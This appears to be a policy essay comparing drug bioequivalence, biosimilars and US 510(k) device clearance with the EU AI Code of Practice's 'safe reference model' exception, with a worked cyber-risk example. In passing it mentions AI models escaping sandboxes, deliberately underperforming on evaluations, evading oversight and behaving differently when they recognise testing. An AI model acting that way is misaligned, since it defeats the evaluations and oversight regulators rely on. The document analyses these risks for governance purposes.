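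To fill the gap, developers first compare the structure and biological activity of the two proteins in the laboratory, then measure levels of the drug in people's blood. For many products they have also run a comparative efficacy trial to check whether patients do equally well on both. These trials take one to three years and cost about $24 million, according to Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development* (2026).

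In October 2025, the FDA proposed dropping the efficacy trial for most biosimilars. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study requirements for most biosimilars*, lists the conditions in the draft guidance:

- Both products come from clonal cell lines (each grown from a single cell), are highly purified, and can be characterised well in the laboratory.
- Scientists generally understand how the original's measurable attributes relate to its clinical effect, and laboratory tests can evaluate those attributes.
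- A study comparing blood levels in people is feasible and clinically relevant.

A trial might still be necessary for a product that acts locally, where blood levels say little about the effect.

The FDA's reason is that efficacy trials are less sensitive than modern laboratory methods. Trials measure what patients care about, but many drugs work at doses where the response has almost levelled off, so a difference in strength may barely change the result. Suppose 90 percent of patients respond to the original and 88 percent respond to a biosimilar that is 20 percent weaker. A trial would need about 3,500 patients in each group to rule out a loss that small, according to the formula for non-inferiority tests. A laboratory test could detect the 20 percent difference in strength directly.

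Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the guidance was due to become final within three to six months. In March 2026, the agency's page for *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025) still labelled it a draft. That month the FDA issued a second draft, which would also cut some studies of blood levels. *美, 바이오시밀러 '비교임상' 부담 낮춘다···"시장 진입 확대"* (안, 2026), a Korean news report from late August, still described the agency as moving towards requiring efficacy trials only where they are scientifically necessary. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars* that makers of biosimilars want the FDA to go further and call laboratory comparison the "new default".

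### Whether AI models meet the same conditions

Bioequivalence works because the measured quantity, the drug's level in the blood, has a known causal link to the effect. Most drugs taken by mouth act through the bloodstream, and the generic contains the same molecule as the original, so equal blood levels should produce equal effects. Equal levels of two different molecules would not show that their effects are equal, so when a company develops a new molecule for the same disease, the FDA wants evidence of how patients fare. The non-inferiority trials in its guidance therefore count outcomes such as strokes or cures.

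A newly trained AI model is more like a new molecule. Two models with the same refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts may behave differently on other prompts, because different internal processes may have produced that rate. Test scores are also weakly linked to harm, as the Active Site trial of novices in the laboratory suggested. The FDA's second condition for skipping a biosimilar trial would be hard to meet, because researchers have no list of internal attributes that together determine how a model behaves.

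The analogy works better when a developer makes a small change to a model it already has, such as compressing it to run more cheaply. The compressed model inherits nearly everything from the original, and similar behaviour on a broad set of tests is good evidence that the compression did little damage. The bupropion case is still a reason for some caution. If the developer tests the compressed model in short chats but sells it for day-long tasks with access to a computer, its extrapolation is much like the one from 150 mg to 300 mg.

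The product also has to stay the same after the comparison. Manufacturing rules are supposed to make next year's tablets match the ones in the study, and the FDA tightened the permitted range of strength for levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, after complaints about quality. A model's weights can be kept more constant than any tablet, but its safety can still change because users find new ways past its safeguards, developers connect it to new tools, and anyone can retrain it if its weights are open. Unlike a tablet, a model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

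AI falls furthest short on the third condition, an original that has been tested in its own right. The original drug's maker typically had to show in clinical trials that the drug worked and that its benefits outweighed its risks for a stated dose and disease. Doctors have usually prescribed the drug for years by the time the first generic arrives. No frontier model has been through a comparable absolute demonstration, and developers often replace a model within months.

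Finally, a generic manufacturer tries to change nothing that matters to the patient, while an AI developer usually releases a new model because it can do more. US drug law allows copies that differ in limited ways, such as in strength or in how the patient takes them, but the company must first get the FDA's permission. The FDA refuses if the company would need new studies to show that the changed product is safe and effective. Under a rule like that, OpenAI could not have relied on an earlier model's safety record to release Astra.

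## Medical devices cleared by resemblance to earlier devices

US law lets medical device makers rely on comparison more freely than generic drug makers can. A company can change a device and still rely on comparison with an earlier one, which may itself have reached the market the same way. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar structure for AI models, so the five decades of American experience with devices deserve a close look.

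The route is called 510(k), after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. According to *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), about 98 percent of the devices that need FDA review before sale take this route. Nearly all the others go through premarket approval, in which the company provides evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) describes the 510(k) standard as "comparative" and premarket approval as relying on "an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness". This is close to the distinction between a comparative safety claim and an absolute demonstration.

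### From predicate to clearance

The law puts devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or patient registries. Class III is for devices that those controls can't make reasonably safe and that support life or could pose an unreasonable risk. A new type of device starts in Class III by default. If the FDA finds it substantially equivalent to a predicate, it joins the predicate's class and the company can sell it.

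The FDA's guidance gives the example of a hypothetical knee implant with a new coating, X. The company first chooses a predicate, here a knee implant with an older coating, A. A predicate can be a device sold before May 28, 1976, when the present law was enacted, a device that the FDA has moved down from Class III, or a device that was itself cleared through 510(k). It can't be a device that the FDA has forced off the market or that a court has found misbranded or adulterated, but it can be one that its own manufacturer has recalled.

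A company may cite several predicates. A new dialysis catheter, for instance, can resemble one existing catheter in the part outside the body and another in the tip. But the company can't match its device to one predicate for intended use and to another, with a different use, for technology. A hip implant with coating X therefore can't serve as a predicate for a new knee implant with the same coating.

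The FDA then checks that the new device and the predicate have the same intended use. The diseases or patients named on the label may differ, unless the difference creates a safety problem that the comparison can't address. A surgical tool for external injuries is a poor predicate for one used inside a body cavity, because the FDA didn't have to consider internal infection when it reviewed the predicate. Similarly, a device cleared for destroying heart tissue isn't automatically acceptable as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. That treatment requires a much more extensive pattern of lesions, with more risk of damage to the heart and nearby organs. Findings that the intended use differs are uncommon, and account for about 10 percent of the FDA's decisions that a device is not substantially equivalent.

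The FDA next compares the devices' technology. Coating X has a different chemical profile from coating A, so the FDA must decide whether this raises a different question of safety or effectiveness. It defines this as a question that didn't apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern for the new device. The questions for coating X are whether the body tolerates it and whether it affects how firmly the implant stays in place. Both also applied to coating A, so the comparison can continue even though the answers may differ. A laser for dissecting embryos fails at this step if its predicate cuts mechanically, because heat damage to the embryo wasn't a concern with the mechanical tool.

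A company can therefore use new technology under 510(k) if the technology brings no new kind of hazard. Whether a hazard counts as new depends largely on how broadly the FDA words the safety question. Asking whether a coating might harm the surrounding tissue could never raise a new question, because that applies to every coating, but the FDA might never have had to ask whether a particular coating's breakdown products damage the kidneys. Most devices in the programme differ technologically from their predicates, yet the FDA says it rarely refuses a device at this step.

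If the coating raises no different questions, the FDA looks at performance data. It first judges the test methods, which the company may borrow from the hip implant with coating X, and then the results. The FDA needs more evidence when the differences are more significant, but by law it may request only the minimum it needs to decide. For a home glucose meter, the company can test both the new meter and the predicate against an accurate laboratory instrument. The new meter passes if its accuracy is equivalent to the predicate's. The statute requires a device with different technology to be "as safe and effective" as a legally marketed one but sets no numerical margin or confidence level, whereas generic drugs have limits of 80 to 125 percent.

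If the data are inadequate, the company can apply again with better data. If the device has a new intended use or raises a different question, it stays in Class III and needs premarket approval or, if its risk is low enough, a De Novo request. Congress introduced De Novo requests in 1997 for devices with no suitable predicate. The company has to show that the available controls give reasonable assurance of the device's safety and effectiveness. If the request is granted, the device can serve as a predicate for others. A chain of predicates that starts with a De Novo device therefore includes something like an absolute demonstration of safety and effectiveness, which many older chains lack.

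### Chains that begin before 1976

In 1976 hospitals were already using thousands of kinds of devices, and Congress left them on the market. The FDA sorted them into classes by type, with advice from expert panels, but their makers had not had to show the agency that each product was safe. These products could still serve as predicates, and so could the devices cleared by comparison with them.

Even a high-risk (Class III) device could go through 510(k) if its type was sold before 1976 and the FDA had not yet ordered makers of that type to seek premarket approval. For some types, that order took decades. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a 2012 review, cites a government audit that found the FDA had cleared 228 of 342 Class III submissions through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007. The auditors concluded that the FDA should either move such devices to a lower class or require full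 approval.

At the FDA's request, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, reviewed the 510(k) process. It concluded in 2011 that the process, with some exceptions, is not designed to assess whether a device is safe and effective. Clearance shows only that a device resembles its predicate, which may never have been assessed for safety and effectiveness. The committee therefore recommended that the FDA design a replacement instead of adjusting 510(k). It did not claim that the devices on sale were generally unsafe.

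The FDA kept the 510(k) route. Its 2014 guidance says that safety and effectiveness underlie every 510(k) decision, and that the agency relies in part on its earlier finding of reasonable assurance for the predicate. This is a good answer to the committee's objection when the predicate came through De Novo, but if the predicate was itself cleared by comparison, the same objection applies to the predicate.

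In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the ASR XL hip implant back through 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. The implant, made by the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy, has a metal ball that moves in a metal cup. The FDA cleared it without a clinical trial, though some of the earlier devices were metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many of them failed. In patients, the ASR XL could shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after about 93,000 people worldwide had received one. British registry data showed that about 13 percent of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years.

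RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, blames the metal-on-metal hip failures on not fully appreciating how new versions differed from earlier devices. Some of those earlier devices were bad implants themselves, which suggests a second problem that closer scrutiny of the differences would not have solved.

In a 2017 paper in *BMJ Open*, Carl Heneghan and colleagues found similar chains for transvaginal mesh, a synthetic net that surgeons implanted to support pelvic organs. Successive claims of equivalence linked 61 mesh products to a few older ones. The researchers found no clinical trial evidence for any of the 61 at the time of clearance, and the first randomised trials appeared a median of five years later. Many women suffered pain, infection, or mesh wearing through the vaginal wall. In 2016 the FDA moved mesh for vaginal repair of prolapse into Class III, and in 2019 it ordered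 the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified 11 older meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976, including Mersilene Mesh, which had 183. For six others, the FDA's database lacked the legally required summary. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned bench tests without details or results, and presented no clinical data. Outsiders therefore can't check the evidence for devices on which hundreds of later clearances depend, although the FDA may have seen evidence that is missing from these records.

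The newest predicate a company cites is 3.6 years old on average, according to *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023). At that rate, a chain of predicates running from 1976 to 2026 would have about 14 links. Because small permitted changes add up, the last device could differ greatly from the first even if each comparison was sound.

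### Recalled predicates and later recalls

Two studies in the same January 2023 issue of *JAMA* tested whether problems with a predicate device predict problems with devices cleared by comparison to it. The FDA numbers recall classes in the opposite order from device classes, so a Class I recall is the most serious and means the product has a high probability of causing serious harm or death.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those 127 (44 percent) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Of the original 156 devices, 104 had also served as predicates, and 50 of those had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

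The researchers selected the 156 devices for having been recalled, so these percentages don't measure the risk of choosing a recalled predicate. To estimate that risk, they compared devices based on recalled predicates with matched controls. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95 percent interval, 3.59 to 11.40).

Everhart and colleagues studied a much broader sample, 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4 percent had had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.31 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none (interval 2.84 to 15.77). But this group made up only 0.8 percent of the sample, or about 280 devices. Nearly 94 percent of devices cited no predicate with an ongoing recall.

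Devices with more predicates had more recalls, with a rise of 1.25 points for each standard deviation increase in the number of predicates. This may be because parts that work well in separate devices can interact badly when a company combines them. Devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls, by 0.78 points per standard deviation. People have had more time to find faults in an older predicate, an advantage that AI developers give up when they use a model released a few months earlier as the baseline.

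Neither study shows that the choice of predicate caused the recalls. Some types of device are much more prone to recall than others, and a device usually has a predicate of its own type. Suppose that 1,000 infusion pumps each have a 5 percent chance of a serious recall and 9,000 simpler devices each have a 0.5 percent chance. Suppose also that every device has one predicate of the same type, with the same chance of recall, and that a predicate's recall has no effect on its descendants. On average, 95 devices would have recalled predicates, and 2.9 percent of those would later be recalled, compared with 0.9 percent of the other 9,905. An analyst who ignored device type would conclude that recalled predicates triple the risk.

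Differences between device types could plausibly be this large. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) covered 48,376 cleared devices and found that recall rates differed widely between types. Kadakia and colleagues used matched controls to reduce the influence of device type, and with a ratio of 6.4, the effect could still be considerable even if the matching was imperfect. The cause also matters less to a regulator deciding which applications to examine closely than it does to a scientist, because a recalled predicate is a useful warning whether the new device inherits a flaw or belongs to a type that is often recalled.

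### The case for the route

Diana Zuckerman and colleagues, whose study the 2012 review summarises, examined 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that 80, or 71 percent, involved devices cleared through 510(k). Critics often point out that most recalled devices came through this route, but if about 98 percent of reviewed devices take it, 71 percent is less than their share. Full approval and the other routes account for very few reviewed devices but up to 22 percent of those recalls.

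*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared recalls of cleared and fully approved devices, using 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017. Cleared devices made up 97 percent of those recalled, but compared with them, fully approved devices had 2.7 times the hazard of any recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. Over nine years, the risk of a Class I recall was 0.9 percent for cleared devices and 5.8 percent for approved ones. The FDA requires full approval for products such as heart valves, whose failures are more likely to kill, so the higher risk doesn't mean that full approval makes devices worse.

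*Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* cites a comparison in which the ranking reverses. It covered the 20 companies with the most recalls and counted 1,461 recalls for 8,202 cleared devices (17.8 percent) against 121 for 7,789 approved ones (1.6 percent). The 7,789 must consist mostly of supplements, which are approvals of changes to existing devices, because the FDA received only 217 original applications for premarket approval from all companies between 2003 and 2007. Counting each supplement as a separate device makes the approved group's recall rate look very low. The study by Dubin and colleagues is better evidence on the risk per device, though neither comparison shows how the same device would have performed under the other route.

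Most cleared devices never have a serious recall. In the plastic surgery study, 11 of 3,194 devices did, or 0.3 percent. Recall rates are an incomplete measure of safety, because a recall happens only after someone notices a fault and connects it to the device. The ASR hips, for example, were on sale for years before DePuy recalled them. Still, if 510(k) regularly let through dangerous products, serious recalls would probably be more common than one per hundred devices in nine years.

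Full approval also has limits. Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices that went through full approval between 2014 and 2023. RAPS reports that they concluded evaluation before sale could not replace close monitoring afterwards. Whichever route a device takes to market, a trial of a few hundred patients will miss a rare fault or one that takes ten years to appear.

The comparison is also much faster and cheaper. In *Medtronic v. Lohr*, a 1996 case about a faulty pacemaker lead, the US Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours reviewing a 510(k), compared with 1,200 hours for premarket approval. Reviews have become more demanding since then, but the FDA has agreed to cut the average total time to a decision from 128 days in 2023 to 112 in 2027, according to MedTech Dive. The law sets the standard 510(k) fee at 4.5 percent of the fee for premarket approval.

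Those savings matter most for small improvements. If every new catheter tip required a clinical trial, some manufacturers would keep selling the old tip, even if the new one was safer. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, a co-author of the study by Everhart and colleagues, says in a University of Minnesota summary that the route "energizes innovation and competition" and that more guidance on predicates could supplement it. Her recommendation fits the evidence, since the worst failures involved long-term implants with little or no clinical data. A regulator can demand more evidence for those implants without requiring trials of every catheter.

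### Software that learns from data

Most medical devices that use AI also enter the US market through 510(k). They are usually narrow tools, such as software that marks possible strokes on a brain scan, and each has a stated use and patient group. That makes them easier to compare than frontier models, which people use for almost anything.

Some chains of predicates begin with a well-tested device. IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, had no suitable predicate. Its maker tested it in about 900 patients at ten primary care sites, and the FDA granted its De Novo request in 2018. In 2020 the agency cleared a competing product, EyeArt, with IDx-DR as the predicate, so EyeArt's maker could compare its software with a product whose accuracy had been measured in clinics.

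Other chains lead back to devices without AI. Urs Muehlematter, Christian Bluethgen and Kerstin Vokinger mapped the predicate networks of cleared AI devices in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023 and found that more than a third of the devices had a predicate that did not use AI. Such a comparison can work if both products do the same job, such as measuring the volume of a heart chamber, and the company tests the results against expert measurements. But the safety record of conventional software does not cover the typical failures of machine learning, such as losing accuracy on images from a hospital whose scanners were absent from the training data. Whether that counts as a different question of safety again depends on the wording, because "Is the measurement accurate?" applies equally to both products.

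*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, a 2025 study, found that 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8 percent) had been recalled, half of them within about 1.2 years of authorisation. Of the 505 devices with a reported clinical performance study, 13 (2.6 percent) had been recalled, compared with 30 of the 398 without one (7.5 percent). The gap may partly reflect the kinds of device that companies choose to study, and many of the studies used old records instead of following new patients.

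*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also from 2025, found the same pattern of recalls soon after clearance, mostly of products without clinical validation. It suggests that the FDA require testing on new patients, or issue clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, proposed a five-year limit in an interview with MedTech Dive. An expiry date would let a company sell a device based on its comparison to an earlier one while gathering evidence about the new device itself, but patients would bear the risk in the meantime.

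AI software also changes more often than most devices. A significant modification normally requires a new 510(k), which is awkward for a company that wants to retrain its software on new scans every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what result the updated version must achieve. If it follows the plan, it can make those changes without another application. For example, a company might promise to release a retrained stroke detector only if it still finds at least 90 percent of strokes in a fixed set of scans.

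The FDA and the company agree on the plan in advance, so the company can't loosen the test after seeing a disappointing result. The plan covers only changes within the device's intended use, so software that began diagnosing a new disease would need a new review. To limit drift between products, Congress also requires any company that uses the device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one the manufacturer has since updated under the plan.

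This arrangement is hard to apply to generative AI, because a system that answers open-ended questions has no fixed list of outputs to test. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) asking for comments on how to assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposal as a "competency-based approach".

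### Reforms of predicates and performance tests

The FDA has tried to improve the choice of predicates without changing the law. In 2018 it considered drawing attention to devices based on predicates more than ten years old, because it thought newer predicates would encourage companies to keep up with better technology. The later finding by Everhart and colleagues on older predicates is evidence against preferring newer ones, so age alone is a poor guide to choosing a predicate.

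The FDA took a different approach in September 2023 with a draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*. It recommends choosing a predicate that was tested with well-established methods, performs at least as well as expected, has no unresolved safety problems from its design or use, and has had no design-related recall. A company would also explain its choice in the public summary. The FDA's *CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program* (2023) introduced the draft alongside two others, on when a 510(k) needs clinical data and on evidence for implants. Together, the three drafts address most of what went wrong with the metal hips and the mesh.

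None of the three 510(k) drafts is binding, and manufacturers want them withdrawn. *Commentors ask FDA to withdraw 510(k) and thermal effects guidances* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the trade group AdvaMed and the device maker Abbott told the FDA that the drafts go beyond the statute and make the process less predictable. Both companies and regulators are more enthusiastic about the rules on software. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* made change control plans a top priority but listed all three 510(k) drafts as "Under Construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the top priorities for fiscal 2027 include finishing the guidance on AI-enabled devices and drafting advice on generative AI.

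Another reform replaces the direct comparison for some simple products. Citeline's *Proposed FDA Guidance Would Provide Alternate Route For 510(k) Applications* reported on the draft in April 2018, and the FDA adopted the policy the following year. For well-understood devices, such as urinary catheters and bone screws, the agency publishes test methods and minimum results based on the performance of devices already on the market. A company whose product meets them doesn't have to test it directly against a predicate, but the product must still have the same intended use and raise no different questions of safety. If the FDA keeps the minimum results fixed, successive products can't gradually fall below them. The agency can write such criteria only where it already knows which properties matter, so the policy suits bone screws better than novel implants.

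Companies can still base a new device on one that its manufacturer has recalled. Joseph Ross of Yale, who worked on the study by Kadakia and colleagues, says in a Medical Xpress article (2023) that closing this loophole would take an act of Congress.

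## Reference models in the EU Code of Practice

Appendix 2 of the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets developers who offer frontier models in the European Union skip some checks on a new model if it is no riskier than a suitable older one. The European Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025.

### How the Code relates to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places transparency and copyright duties on every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market (a "provider"). Article 55 adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk", broadly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. According to CSET's *How to Comply with the AI Act* (2025), these are currently models whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Code's drafters expected the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers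 at a time, according to interface, a think tank, which estimates that the threshold would capture about 33 models.

The Act states the safety duties in general terms, and the voluntary Code details how to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, and even signatories can't treat adherence to the Code as conclusive proof.

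*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a main procedure that is close to an absolute demonstration. Before release, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. The provider must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It sets its own criteria for what is acceptable but must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Appendix 2 provides an exception to parts of this procedure.

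### The conditions in Appendix 2

The comparison works one risk at a time, so a new model can qualify for cyberattacks and fail for biological weapons. The provider first needs what the Code calls a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before July 10, 2025, or it has completed the Code's full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
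2. The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models, and for any other model if the provider has everything it would need to carry out a full assessment, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

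1. The provider doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. On relevant, state-of-the-art, "light-weight" benchmarks, all its scores are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. There is no known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount, and no other reason to think that the risk has increased.

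The second condition in the first list rules out most comparisons with a competitor's closed model, because the provider won't have the weights. Even an open-weight model may not automatically qualify, since a full assessment can draw on training details that its developer never published.

Appendix 2 also rules out the common argument that a more capable model can be released because stronger safeguards make up for its greater capability. Claude Mythos 5.2 broke out of its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, but it was also better at finding software flaws. Unless that gain in capability was minor, Mythos 5.2 couldn't qualify under Appendix 2 for cyber risk with Mythos 5 as the reference, however much better it behaved. Anthropic would have to defend such a model through the full assessment. Appendix 2 is therefore much narrower than a general claim that a new model adds no risk. It is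 also easier to check, because nobody has to work out whether stronger safeguards offset greater capability.

The provider must also include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for uncertainty, such as gaps in its knowledge of the reference model or errors in measurement. This margin makes the comparison stricter, whereas the "negligible margin of error" makes it more lenient, as the margin in a non-inferiority test does. A non-inferiority test with a small margin could satisfy both requirements, but the Code doesn't require such a test or give numbers for "negligible", "minor" or "material".

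### Which duties become lighter

| Duty | What the Code normally requires | When the provider can skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Outside access after release | Independent evaluators get free access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' written reasoning where it exists | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer |
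| Six-monthly reports | The provider updates the AI Office at least every six months on its most capable models | If the model is similarly safe or safer on every risk the provider has identified |
| Public summary of the model report | The provider publishes one where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Public summary of the safety framework | The provider publishes one where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | If all the provider's models are similarly safe or safer |

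The rule for public model summaries doesn't specify how many risks a model must qualify on, whereas the rule for six-monthly reports explicitly requires it to qualify on every identified risk. A provider could argue that qualifying on one risk is enough for the summary rule. That would be a strange result, since the public would lose its summary of the other three risks.

Skipping outside evaluation probably saves the most time. The Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, so a provider could release a model up to a month sooner. The provider still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents. Its one extra duty is to explain in its report to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions.

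METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can copy, contains a more generous version of the exception. Its sample clause lets a company run its own "lighter-touch evaluations" and simplify its reporting. The Code lists no such relief for a provider's own evaluations, although it lets providers reuse earlier assessments of a model if they are still appropriate. METR warns that its template may not fully comply with the Code.

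A separate exception covers protection against theft. A provider can skip the Code's security measures for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little from stealing it. Unlike a safe reference model, the downloadable model doesn't have to be safe or to have been assessed, so one powerful open release can exempt every weaker model in Europe from the security measures.

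### An invented model and its cyber risk

Suppose a provider released model A in February 2026 after a full assessment. It now wants to release model B, a compressed version that costs a fifth as much to run, and to use A as the reference model for cyberattacks. A meets all three conditions because it passed the assessment, it belongs to the provider, and nothing has gone wrong since.

When assessing model A, the provider considered criminals using it to write ransomware and a skilled team using it to attack a power grid. Model B doesn't enable any new kind of attack, but it is a fifth of the price, so an attacker with a fixed budget can make five times as many attempts. The provider can't ignore this because the Code lists scalability among the sources of systemic risk. The provider decides to limit security work to verified customers and cap how much each can do, so that the lower price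 doesn't multiply the number of attacks.

The provider then runs three benchmarks, with 500 independent tasks in each.

| Benchmark | Model A | Model B | 95 percent interval for the change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in source code | 62.0% | 59.5% | −8.6 to 3.6 |
| Writing working exploits | 41.0% | 41.4% | −5.7 to 6.5 |
| Attacking a simulated network | 18.0% | 16.0% | −6.7 to 2.7 |

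B scores slightly higher than A at writing exploits. A rule that allowed no increase would fail B, but that rule makes little sense, because a model exactly as capable as A would have only about a one in eight chance of scoring no higher on all three benchmarks. If the provider instead treated an increase of up to two points as negligible, B would still fail, because none of the three results rules out a larger increase, even though two of B's scores went down. With 10,000 tasks in each benchmark, the upper bounds would fall to −1.1, 1.8 and −1.0 points, and B would pass. But a set of 10,000 hacking tasks is not light-weight, so the Code's call for quick tests conflicts with its requirement for a wide safety margin.

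Finally, the provider finds that compression has weakened B's refusals. A refuses 97 percent of harmful requests and B only 93 percent, so B complies more than twice as often. This is a known difference in safeguards, so B fails the last condition. The three benchmarks would not have shown it because they measure capability. After more training, B refuses as often as A and qualifies. The provider can then release B without outside testing for cyber risk, but B still needs outside testing for biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation unless it qualifies for those risks too.

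Months later, criminals use A to shut down a group of hospitals, and the provider can no longer defend A as a safe reference. It has six months either to find another reference model for B or to complete every check it skipped for B. Under the Code, a serious incident involving a similar model is also a reason to update B's report within a reasonable time, and similar models include reference models. If B's own risk turns out to be unacceptable, the provider has to reduce it, which may mean restricting or withdrawing B before the six months are up.

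### Models from before July 2025

The date in the first condition resembles the 1976 cut-off for medical devices in the United States. A model released before the Code came out can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. The provider must have no reasonable grounds for thinking the model unsafe, but this is a much weaker requirement than having evidence that it is safe.

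The exemption for older models matters less each year for the most capable new models. A flagship model released in late 2026 will score far above any mid-2025 model on most benchmarks, so it can't qualify by comparison with one. Small, cheap models may still qualify because they often perform about as well as the previous year's flagships.

Some of those flagships were already a concern. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and METR notes that, as a precaution, the company treated it as a model that may have reached its threshold for biological risk. Opus 4 was released early enough to be a reference model, but the case for its safety relied on extra safeguards that Anthropic added at release. A compact model with similar skill in biology and weaker safeguards would fail the third condition for new models, if its developer looked for the difference.

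### Benchmarks and self-assessment

Appendix 2 relies heavily on benchmarks, since they are the only direct measurement of both models that it requires. They suit some of the four risks better than others. A model that is worse at hacking is probably less useful to a hacker, but loss of control depends partly on a model's tendencies, and a model with lower scores may be just as prone to evade oversight.

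A low score can be a bad sign if the model has deliberately underperformed. The Code addresses this by requiring providers to run these benchmarks under its general rules for evaluations, which call for state-of-the-art methods of drawing out a model's abilities and limiting deception. A provider that follows those rules closely has a much better basis for comparison than the word "light-weight" suggests, but it has to do more of the work that the exception was meant to save.

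The provider decides whether its own model qualifies, and the Code doesn't require prior approval. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale. If the Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit an interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report has to explain why the risks are acceptable, but the specific justification for using Appendix 2 can be left for the full report.

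A provider can do without outside evaluators if it finds no difference between the models, even though those evaluators would be well placed to notice a difference it had missed. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes this exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". That is stricter than the Code's text, which requires the provider to justify its conclusion but doesn't require anyone else to accept it before release.

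Regulators will also find these justifications hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological evaluations differ between providers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is partly enforcing the rules using definitions that providers wrote themselves, and proposes a public taxonomy of choices such as what counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Disclosing such choices would be useful for Appendix 2, where two providers could define "negligible" differently and both report compliance.

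### Whether an exempt model can become a reference

If model B could serve as the reference for a model C, and C for a model D, the Code would allow chains of predicates like those for medical devices. The Code doesn't address this directly, but its wording suggests that B can't be a reference. A reference model released after the Code came out must have completed the full assessment. A model that skipped parts of the assessment hasn't done so, since the six-month rule requires a provider whose reference model fails to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts of the full" assessment.

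A provider could reply that the duty to use outside evaluators contains its own exception, so a provider whose model falls under the exception has met every requirement of the full assessment. This reading is possible, but it makes the six-month rule hard to explain, because no part of the assessment would be left to complete.

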